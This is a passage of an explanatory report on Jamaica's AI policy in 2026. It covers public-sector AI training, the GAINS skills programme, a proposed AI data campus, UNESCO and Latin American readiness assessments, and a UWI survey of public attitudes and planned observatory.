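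A month after the directive, Forrest told a conference of the Jamaican diaspora in Montego Bay that AI training, covering ethics as well as efficiency, would become mandatory for government officers "from top all the way down". According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Government workers to receive mandatory training in AI* (2026), Forrest acknowledged that some public servants dislike the technology because they fear it will take their work. The announcement included no start date, course length or number of staff, so no one can yet tell whether the government is keeping to it.

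The programme for the wider public is more definite. On 2 June Wheatley announced Growing AI Innovation and National Skills (GAINS), a six-week course that the government plans to offer in all 63 parliamentary constituencies. The Office of the Prime Minister's *Government Launches Growing AI Innovation and National Skills Programme* gives its budget as 545 million Jamaican dollars, or about US$3.4 million at roughly J$160 to the US dollar. The "$545 million" in some press reports is also in Jamaican dollars.

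Unlike the 2024 action plan, GAINS has money and named institutions. The Jamaica Social Investment Fund will run it, the Social Development Commission will recruit participants, and the national training agency, HEART/NSTA Trust, will certify them. Classes will use existing community internet centres. Some at-risk young people will receive J$50,000 a month while they study.

But the budget is small for a national programme. Divided equally, it comes to about J$8.7 million per constituency. A stipend for the full six weeks would cost around J$75,000, so each constituency could fund about 115 stipends if the organisers spent nothing on teachers or equipment. Not every participant will qualify for a stipend, but the programme still seems likely to reach only thousands of people, far fewer than work in the outsourcing industry alone.

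Christopher Brown, the opposition People's National Party's spokesperson on science and technology, raised AI's threat to outsourcing jobs in Parliament on the day Wheatley announced GAINS. He gave the example of a young constituent whose job in Kingston pays for the care of her two children back home, and accused the government of being reactive, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Brown questions Govt’s plans for BPO sector under threat from AI* (2026). WiredJa's account of the speech adds the complaints that Jamaica still had no enacted AI policy nearly three years after the task force began and had no funded reskilling programme. GAINS at least partly addresses the lack of reskilling, but Jamaica had no enacted AI policy in June and still has none.

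### The infrastructure memorandum

The missing policy became a political issue in November. On the 15th, Prime Minister Andrew Holness told a conference of the governing Jamaica Labour Party in Montego Bay that the government had approved a memorandum of understanding with a group of overseas investors to explore building AI infrastructure in Jamaica. The aim was for the country to help create the technology as well as consume it. Such memorandums state an intention to work together and are usually not legally binding. Holness did not name the investors or give details, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Jamaica to explore establishment of AI infrastructure* (2026).

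Brown replied the next day that the policy should have come before the memorandum. "An MOU should flow from policy, not stand in for it," he said in a statement reported in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Opposition calls for disclosure of AI infrastructure MOU* (2026). He wanted the government to table the memorandum in Parliament, name the investors and explain who would pay for any upgrades to the water and electricity systems. He also asked for an independent public assessment of the environmental effects, and for no further agreements on AI infrastructure until a national policy with energy and water safeguards was before Parliament.

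Morris Dixon, now the information minister, responded for the government on 18 November. The Jamaica Gleaner's *AI plans under scrutiny* (2026) reported her saying that the memorandum was exploratory and that there was no deal. Cabinet had required that any project have no impact on Jamaica's water systems and draw no power from the electricity grid. She accepted that the public's concerns were valid and promised to consult the communities affected. She also said that no agreement was at the signing stage, so it is unclear whether even the memorandum has been signed. The same day, Alando Terrelonge, a government MP, asked for AI data centres in Portmore, across the harbour from Kingston, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Terrelonge bats for AI data centres to be built in Portmore* (2026).

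Holness gave the first detailed description on 4 December, at a technology conference in Hanover, western Jamaica. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Holness sheds light on AI infrastructure MOU* (2026) describes a privately funded special economic zone worth several billion US dollars, built around an AI "data campus", with space for manufacturing, logistics, farming and outsourcing. Solar panels and batteries would power it, with natural gas as a back-up, and treated waste water would cool it in a closed loop. Holness said it could become Jamaica's largest private investment and create thousands of permanent jobs.

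These plans match Cabinet's two conditions on paper. They also address part of the task force's warning about energy, since the investor would pay for the power supply. How realistic they are depends on the size of the campus, which Holness did not give in that account. The Gleaner's editorial board put the demand of a standard hyperscale data centre at 200 to 750 megawatts around the clock. Solar panels produce on average about a fifth of their rated output, so even the lower figure would require roughly 1,000 megawatts of panels, plus batteries to last the night, unless gas supplied much of the power. The board noted that a country like Jamaica could instead build a centre of 20 to 25 megawatts for domestic use, though it questioned whether that would pay.

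Holness described the memorandum as "purely exploratory" and said it did not oblige anyone to proceed. He asked critics not to kill the idea before it had started. A state body, the National Reconstruction and Resilience Authority, will spend six months checking the investor and assessing the project's feasibility, environmental effects and benefits to the country. Cabinet will then decide whether to proceed, subject to regulatory approvals.

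The speech met some of Brown's demands. The public now knows roughly what the project is and how its promoters would power it, and there will be an environmental review, though a government authority will lead it. The investors are still unnamed and the memorandum is still unpublished. Both sides have a point in the underlying disagreement. An exploratory agreement leaves Cabinet free to refuse, and a government can learn from a serious proposal before it writes general rules. But Cabinet will judge this proposal against conditions that a minister announced at a press briefing, and it can change those whenever it likes, whereas a policy before Parliament would be harder to adjust to suit a particular investor.

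The Gleaner's editorial board wanted the task force to open public hearings on AI strategy, and Wheatley to table a white paper, a formal statement of what the government intends. A joint select committee of the House and Senate would then examine the paper and take written and oral submissions. The board argued that this need not interrupt the task force, and it wanted the result to fit within common CARICOM rules. Parliamentary hearings would let committee members question ministers and experts in public and set out their own conclusions. A consultation website doesn't allow this, and people who send comments to one may never learn what became of them.

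Cabinet could still assess the data campus under a policy that Parliament has already examined, provided that the overdue draft appears soon and the task force delivers its legislative framework by the February 2027 deadline. If the authority began its review in December, it would finish around June 2027, four months after the framework is due.

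## How ready for AI is Jamaica, and what does research at Mona add?

According to UNESCO's Readiness Assessment and an index of Latin American and Caribbean countries, many Jamaicans can get online and use AI products from abroad, but the country spends little on research, has almost no computing power suited to AI, and has no AI law or body to enforce one. A survey from the Mona campus adds data on what ordinary Jamaicans know about AI and what they want the government to do about it.

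### How UNESCO assesses a country

A lead expert runs a Readiness Assessment with a national steering committee and sorts the findings into five dimensions, from law and regulation to science and education. According to UNESCO's *AI Readiness Assessment Methodology Validation Workshop in Antigua and Barbuda* (2024), the assessment involves identifying organisations with a stake in AI, consulting and interviewing people, and analysing research. More than 50 countries were taking part by 2024.

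The findings then go to a validation workshop. In Trinidad and Tobago, the lead expert, Letetia Addison, held consultations in January 2026 and presented the results on 27 February to more than 50 invited people from government, universities, companies, civil society and development agencies (UWI, 2026). Their job was to verify and refine the findings before the final report. Participants at the Antiguan workshop wanted another round of national consultations and said that statistics were hard to get. The reviewers in this kind of validation are informed people, some of them from the institutions under assessment. They can point out a law or programme that the expert has missed, but they can't supply data that nobody has collected.

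Erica Simmons, who also co-wrote UNESCO's Roadmap, was the lead expert in Jamaica, and the national task force was the steering committee. The European Union paid for the project. The Office of the Prime Minister's *Jamaica Takes the Lead on AI* puts the number of people consulted at "over 196", nearly half of them women. The task force's role made the results more likely to be used, but it also means that the assessment is not an independent check on the task force's 2024 recommendations.

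### What the assessment found in Jamaica

UNESCO presented the report on 1 April 2026. Dennis Zulu, the UN's resident coordinator in Jamaica, summarised the findings for the UN Development Coordination Office (UN DCO). IRIE FM's *Frequent power outages and high data costs identified as gaps* (2026) reports further findings that Simmons gave at the launch. The table sorts the main findings by dimension.

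| Dimension | Strengths | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | Data Protection Act and Cybercrimes Act | No AI law and no dedicated oversight body |
| Technology and infrastructure | 85% of people use the internet | Frequent power cuts, weaker rural connections, little computing capacity outside universities |
| Economy | A growing technology sector | High data costs, and a need for more investment in AI |
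| Society and culture | A young population used to digital technology | Gender gaps, and too little AI literacy in communities |
| Science and education | Strong universities and colleges | Research and development (R&D) at 0.06% of GDP; 13 AI publications from 2019 to 2024 |

The R&D figure covers all research. Jamaica's GDP was about US$19.4 billion in 2023, so 0.06% would be less than US$12 million a year. The percentage may be old, however. The Latin American index uses the same percentage but gives no year for it, although it dates its population, GDP and internet use figures to 2023.

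Wheatley drew four priorities from the report:

- Pass AI legislation on accountability, bias and explainability, meaning the ability to explain how a system reached a decision.
- Set up a National AI Oversight and Implementation Council to coordinate governance across sectors.
- Teach AI from early childhood to university and vocational college, narrow the gender gap in science and technology, and expand community courses.
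- Use AI to raise productivity in farming, tourism, health care and public services, and attract investors.

The council resembles the committee that the task force proposed in 2024. The council's name combines two jobs that can conflict, because a body responsible for starting AI projects has a reason to supervise them leniently. The 2024 plan partly avoided this conflict by adding a separate regulator later. A council could start sooner, but someone outside it would need the power to investigate complaints about the projects it promoted.

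### Was Jamaica first in the Caribbean?

Wheatley described Jamaica as "among the first" Caribbean countries to complete the assessment, and the dates support that. It may not have been the first, because Antigua and Barbuda held its validation workshop on 27 September 2024, 18 months before Jamaica's launch. The CTU task force counted both countries' assessments as complete by early 2026.

Jamaica may still have published its report before Antigua. An undated Real News Antigua article places the launch of Antigua's report soon after a new government was sworn in. The article describes the report as a joint product with the International Telecommunication Union and lists five dimensions that differ from UNESCO's standard ones, so the final document may combine two methods. The report rates Antigua highly on connectivity and digital government services. It recommends more AI teaching in schools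 and colleges, and a national AI centre at the University of the West Indies.

Trinidad and Tobago was behind both. Its report was tentatively due in May 2026, a month after Jamaica's.

### The Latin American index

ECLAC and Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence rank countries in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA, from its Spanish name). According to ECLAC's *Latin America and the Caribbean Accelerate the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2025 edition has more than 100 measures in three dimensions: enabling factors (infrastructure, data and skills); research, development and adoption; and governance (national strategy, international participation and regulation).

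*Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) ranks Jamaica 13th of 19 countries, with 31.61 points out of 100, compared with a regional average of 42.98. The weights in the table below were calculated from the published scores, and they also reproduce the totals for Honduras and the region.

| Dimension | Jamaica | Regional average | Implied weight | Points lost against the average |
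|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors | 38.70 | 43.81 | 40% | 2.04 |
| Research, development and adoption | 29.80 | 38.75 | 35% | 3.13 |
| Governance | 22.79 | 47.57 | 25% | 6.20 |
| Total | 31.61 | 42.98 | 100% | 11.37 |

Governance has the smallest weight but accounts for more than half of Jamaica's shortfall. Half of the governance score is for "vision and institutions", meaning a national strategy, a body to lead it and ways for the public to take part. Jamaica scored 1.39 on this, compared with an average of 37.51. An average score would have raised its total by about 4.5 points, even with no new computers or researchers. The overdue national policy could therefore improve Jamaica's rank quickly, but a better rank would be weak evidence of practical progress.

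Other weaknesses would take longer to fix. Jamaica scored 5.71 for computing, about a quarter of the average, because the index recorded no high-performance computers or graphics processors in the country. UNESCO's assessors found some computing capacity in universities, but it may be too small to count. Jamaica also came last of the 19 countries for innovation and development, and its government's adoption of AI scored less than half the regional average.

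Jamaica did better on access and privacy. It received full marks for its data-protection rules, and 52% of households had a computer, the fourth-highest share in the region. Jamaica had 2.9 visits to AI websites per internet user, close to the average of 3.1, and about three-quarters of visits to AI tools were for generating text. Soto and colleagues conclude that Jamaicans use ready-made tools more than they build their own.

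Jamaica's fifth-place score for "AI literacy" is almost exactly the average of the three components described in the pages on Jamaica: English proficiency, early science education and early AI education. Jamaica came first in the region for English, which is unsurprising for an English-speaking country in a mostly Spanish-speaking group. English is useful for working with AI models, but the score doesn't measure how many adults understand what a model can get wrong.

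Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. ILIA's *Ficha Jamaica* (2024) recorded a score of 32.38 and 12th place when the country first entered the index. The compilers later recalculated that score as 29.99, which turned an apparent fall in 2025 into a rise, and they warn that the two editions are not directly comparable. Jamaica is also below average in a region that attracts little AI investment. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Jamaica ranks 13th in regional AI index, UN body reports* (2026), Latin America and the Caribbean produce 6.6% of the world's GDP but receive 1.12% of its AI investment.

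The 2026 edition came out on 20 October and added Trinidad and Tobago, bringing the total to 20 countries. Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial* (2026) lists scores for 13 of them, the lowest being Trinidad and Tobago's 35.5. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) lists seven countries with fewer than 35 points, with Paraguay first and Jamaica second. Jamaica was therefore 14th at best, and 15th if that list is in order of score. The addition of Trinidad and Tobago would by itself have moved Jamaica down one place. The two are the only CARICOM members in the index, so it can't be used to compare either with Barbados or Guyana.

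The Jamaica Gleaner's *Latin America and the Caribbean urged to take ownership of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 85% of the countries in the new edition have a national AI strategy in force or in development, but only Brazil and Colombia have explicitly set aside a budget for AI in their national frameworks.

### What Jamaicans know and want

The best evidence about the public comes from a survey by the Sir Arthur Lewis Institute of Social and Economic Studies (SALISES), a University of the West Indies research institute with a branch at Mona. Its researchers surveyed 1,072 adults across all 14 parishes between October and December 2025. Stephen Johnson, who led the study with the institute's director, Lloyd Waller, presented the findings on 12 May 2026, according to SALISES's *Launch and Presentation of Findings* (2026).

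SALISES had earlier announced a national study of "knowledge, attitudes and practices" on AI. Such surveys, common in public health, measure separately what people know, think and do. Someone may use a chatbot daily without knowing that it invents facts, or approve of AI without being able to afford a device. The readiness study covered all three subjects, as well as trust, fears, access and training.

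The researchers combined the answers into a single Public AI Readiness Score, which Johnson described before the launch as "not just a number", in a preview in the Jamaica Observer (2026). The newspaper's two accounts of the event leave the number out. The separate results are more useful to a ministry anyway, since a combined score depends on how much weight the researchers give to, say, trust compared with internet access. The Jamaica Observer (2026) report on the launch gave three of them:

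- 81% supported strict government regulation and oversight of AI.
- 30% had any familiarity with misinformation and deepfakes, which are fake but realistic recordings or images.
- 6% had formal training in AI.

If SALISES drew its sample at random, the margin of error would be at most about three percentage points, too small to change any of the three findings. The published accounts describe the spread of respondents across urban, rural and suburban areas but not how the researchers chose them. Hurricane Melissa struck during the survey period, so people in the worst-hit areas may have been harder to reach, and some answers about internet access may reflect storm damage. Even so, a survey across every parish is a better guide to public opinion than UNESCO's open online questionnaire for the Roadmap.

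According to an attendee's account in a Jamaica Observer (2026) column, readiness was highest among younger, richer, university-educated and well-connected people. It was lowest among older adults, retirees and people with low incomes or less schooling. The main barriers were the price of devices and internet access, a lack of training, poor understanding of risks and uneven infrastructure. The researchers expect AI to widen existing inequalities unless the government acts.

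They recommended national literacy campaigns, AI teaching through bodies such as the national training agency, and AI learning hubs for poor and rural areas. The government's GAINS programme would meet part of this need, but it would not make phones or data plans cheaper, so some graduates could lose regular access to AI when their course ended.

At the launch, Cordel Green, the head of the Broadcasting Commission, argued that digital media and information literacy is "the most important regulatory tool" of the digital age. His view differs in emphasis from that of the 81% who want strict regulation. Green's argument is strongest for scams and deepfakes, which spread faster than a regulator can respond and often come from abroad. But literacy does little for someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system, who needs a legal right to challenge the decision. The respondents also wanted people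 to remain accountable for important decisions, with AI in a supporting role.

### The observatory's plans

The readiness study also led SALISES to plan a permanent source of information on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. SALISES (2026) announced this GenAI4D ("generative AI for development") Observatory on 26 January. It is meant to cover Jamaica and the rest of the Caribbean in its first two years, then small islands in the Atlantic, Indian Ocean and Pacific in the third.

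| Part of the observatory | What SALISES plans |
|---|---|
| Readiness index | A score for Jamaica covering governance, infrastructure, skills, ethics and affordability |
| Project registry | A searchable list of AI projects in Jamaica and other Caribbean islands |
| Training | 500 practitioners by 2027, at least half of them women or young people |
| Pilots | 30 small trials, including AI assistants for health workers |
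| Policy support | Studies of 10 countries, with reform plans lasting 18 to 24 months |
| Accountability | A national register of AI risks and yearly independent tests of national AI systems |

Unlike the survey's public score, the readiness index would also rate laws and infrastructure. SALISES describes some of these services in the present tense on the observatory's web page, but the page has no index scores, registry entries or number of people trained. So far the institute has delivered a detailed plan and the survey behind the project. The January announcement included no budget.

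Some of the targets are much easier than others. SALISES can train people and compile a registry from public information. It could test government AI systems every year only if ministries gave outsiders access, which a university has no power to demand. The country studies would depend on officials elsewhere in the Caribbean but could be valuable in places without their own university campus.

Mona also hosts training for the region's officials. The CTU's *3rd School of Digital Transformation and Innovation for the Caribbean* (2026) scheduled a four-day course there, starting on 29 June, for policymakers with at least seven years' experience and for regulators, academics and people from industry.

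### Thirteen publications in six years

UNESCO's assessors recorded just over two AI publications a year for all of Jamaica. That is surprisingly few for a country with a computing department at Mona, where Daniel Coore and Gunjan Mansingh work, and a second university in the capital. Zulu's summary does not explain how the assessors counted publications, and a different method could give a very different result.

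A count of Jamaican AI papers would depend on the database used. Some databases include only selected journals, while others also cover conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their work. The count would also depend on the definition of AI. If a Mona researcher used machine learning to find patterns in hospital records and published the results in a medical journal, a search for "artificial intelligence" in titles could miss the paper. Counting only papers with a lead author in Jamaica, rather than every paper with a Jamaican author, would exclude many collaborations with foreign universities.

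The Latin American index takes its publication data from OpenAlex, a free research catalogue with broad coverage. Like UNESCO's results, its results show that Jamaica produces little AI research. In the 2025 edition, the country was below average for AI publications and active AI researchers per million people, but fifth in the region for publications per researcher and 12th for research overall. This suggests that Jamaica has too few AI researchers, but that they are fairly productive. The figure of 13 could be right under a narrow definition, but it is not a reliable measure of all Mona's work with AI.

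Soto and colleagues also note that Jamaica has no specialised AI research centre. The University of the West Indies (UWI) opened its AI Innovation Centre in 2025 at St Augustine in Trinidad, and calls it the largest AI centre in the Caribbean. Mona researchers can work with it, but a centre in Kingston would make it easier for them to recruit doctoral students and share equipment.

A count of papers also leaves out other kinds of work. The website Caribbean AI mentions student AI start-ups from Kingston's other university, the University of Technology (UTech). UTech also planned a 2026 symposium on whether Caribbean higher education is ready for AI, according to the Jamaica Observer's *UTech Jamaica AI symposium 2026 to examine Caribbean higher education readiness* (2026). At Mona, the SALISES observatory intends to build datasets for Caribbean Creoles, which include Jamaican Patois. Even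 if no journal article came from such a dataset, developers could use it to test whether a speech system works for Jamaican callers.
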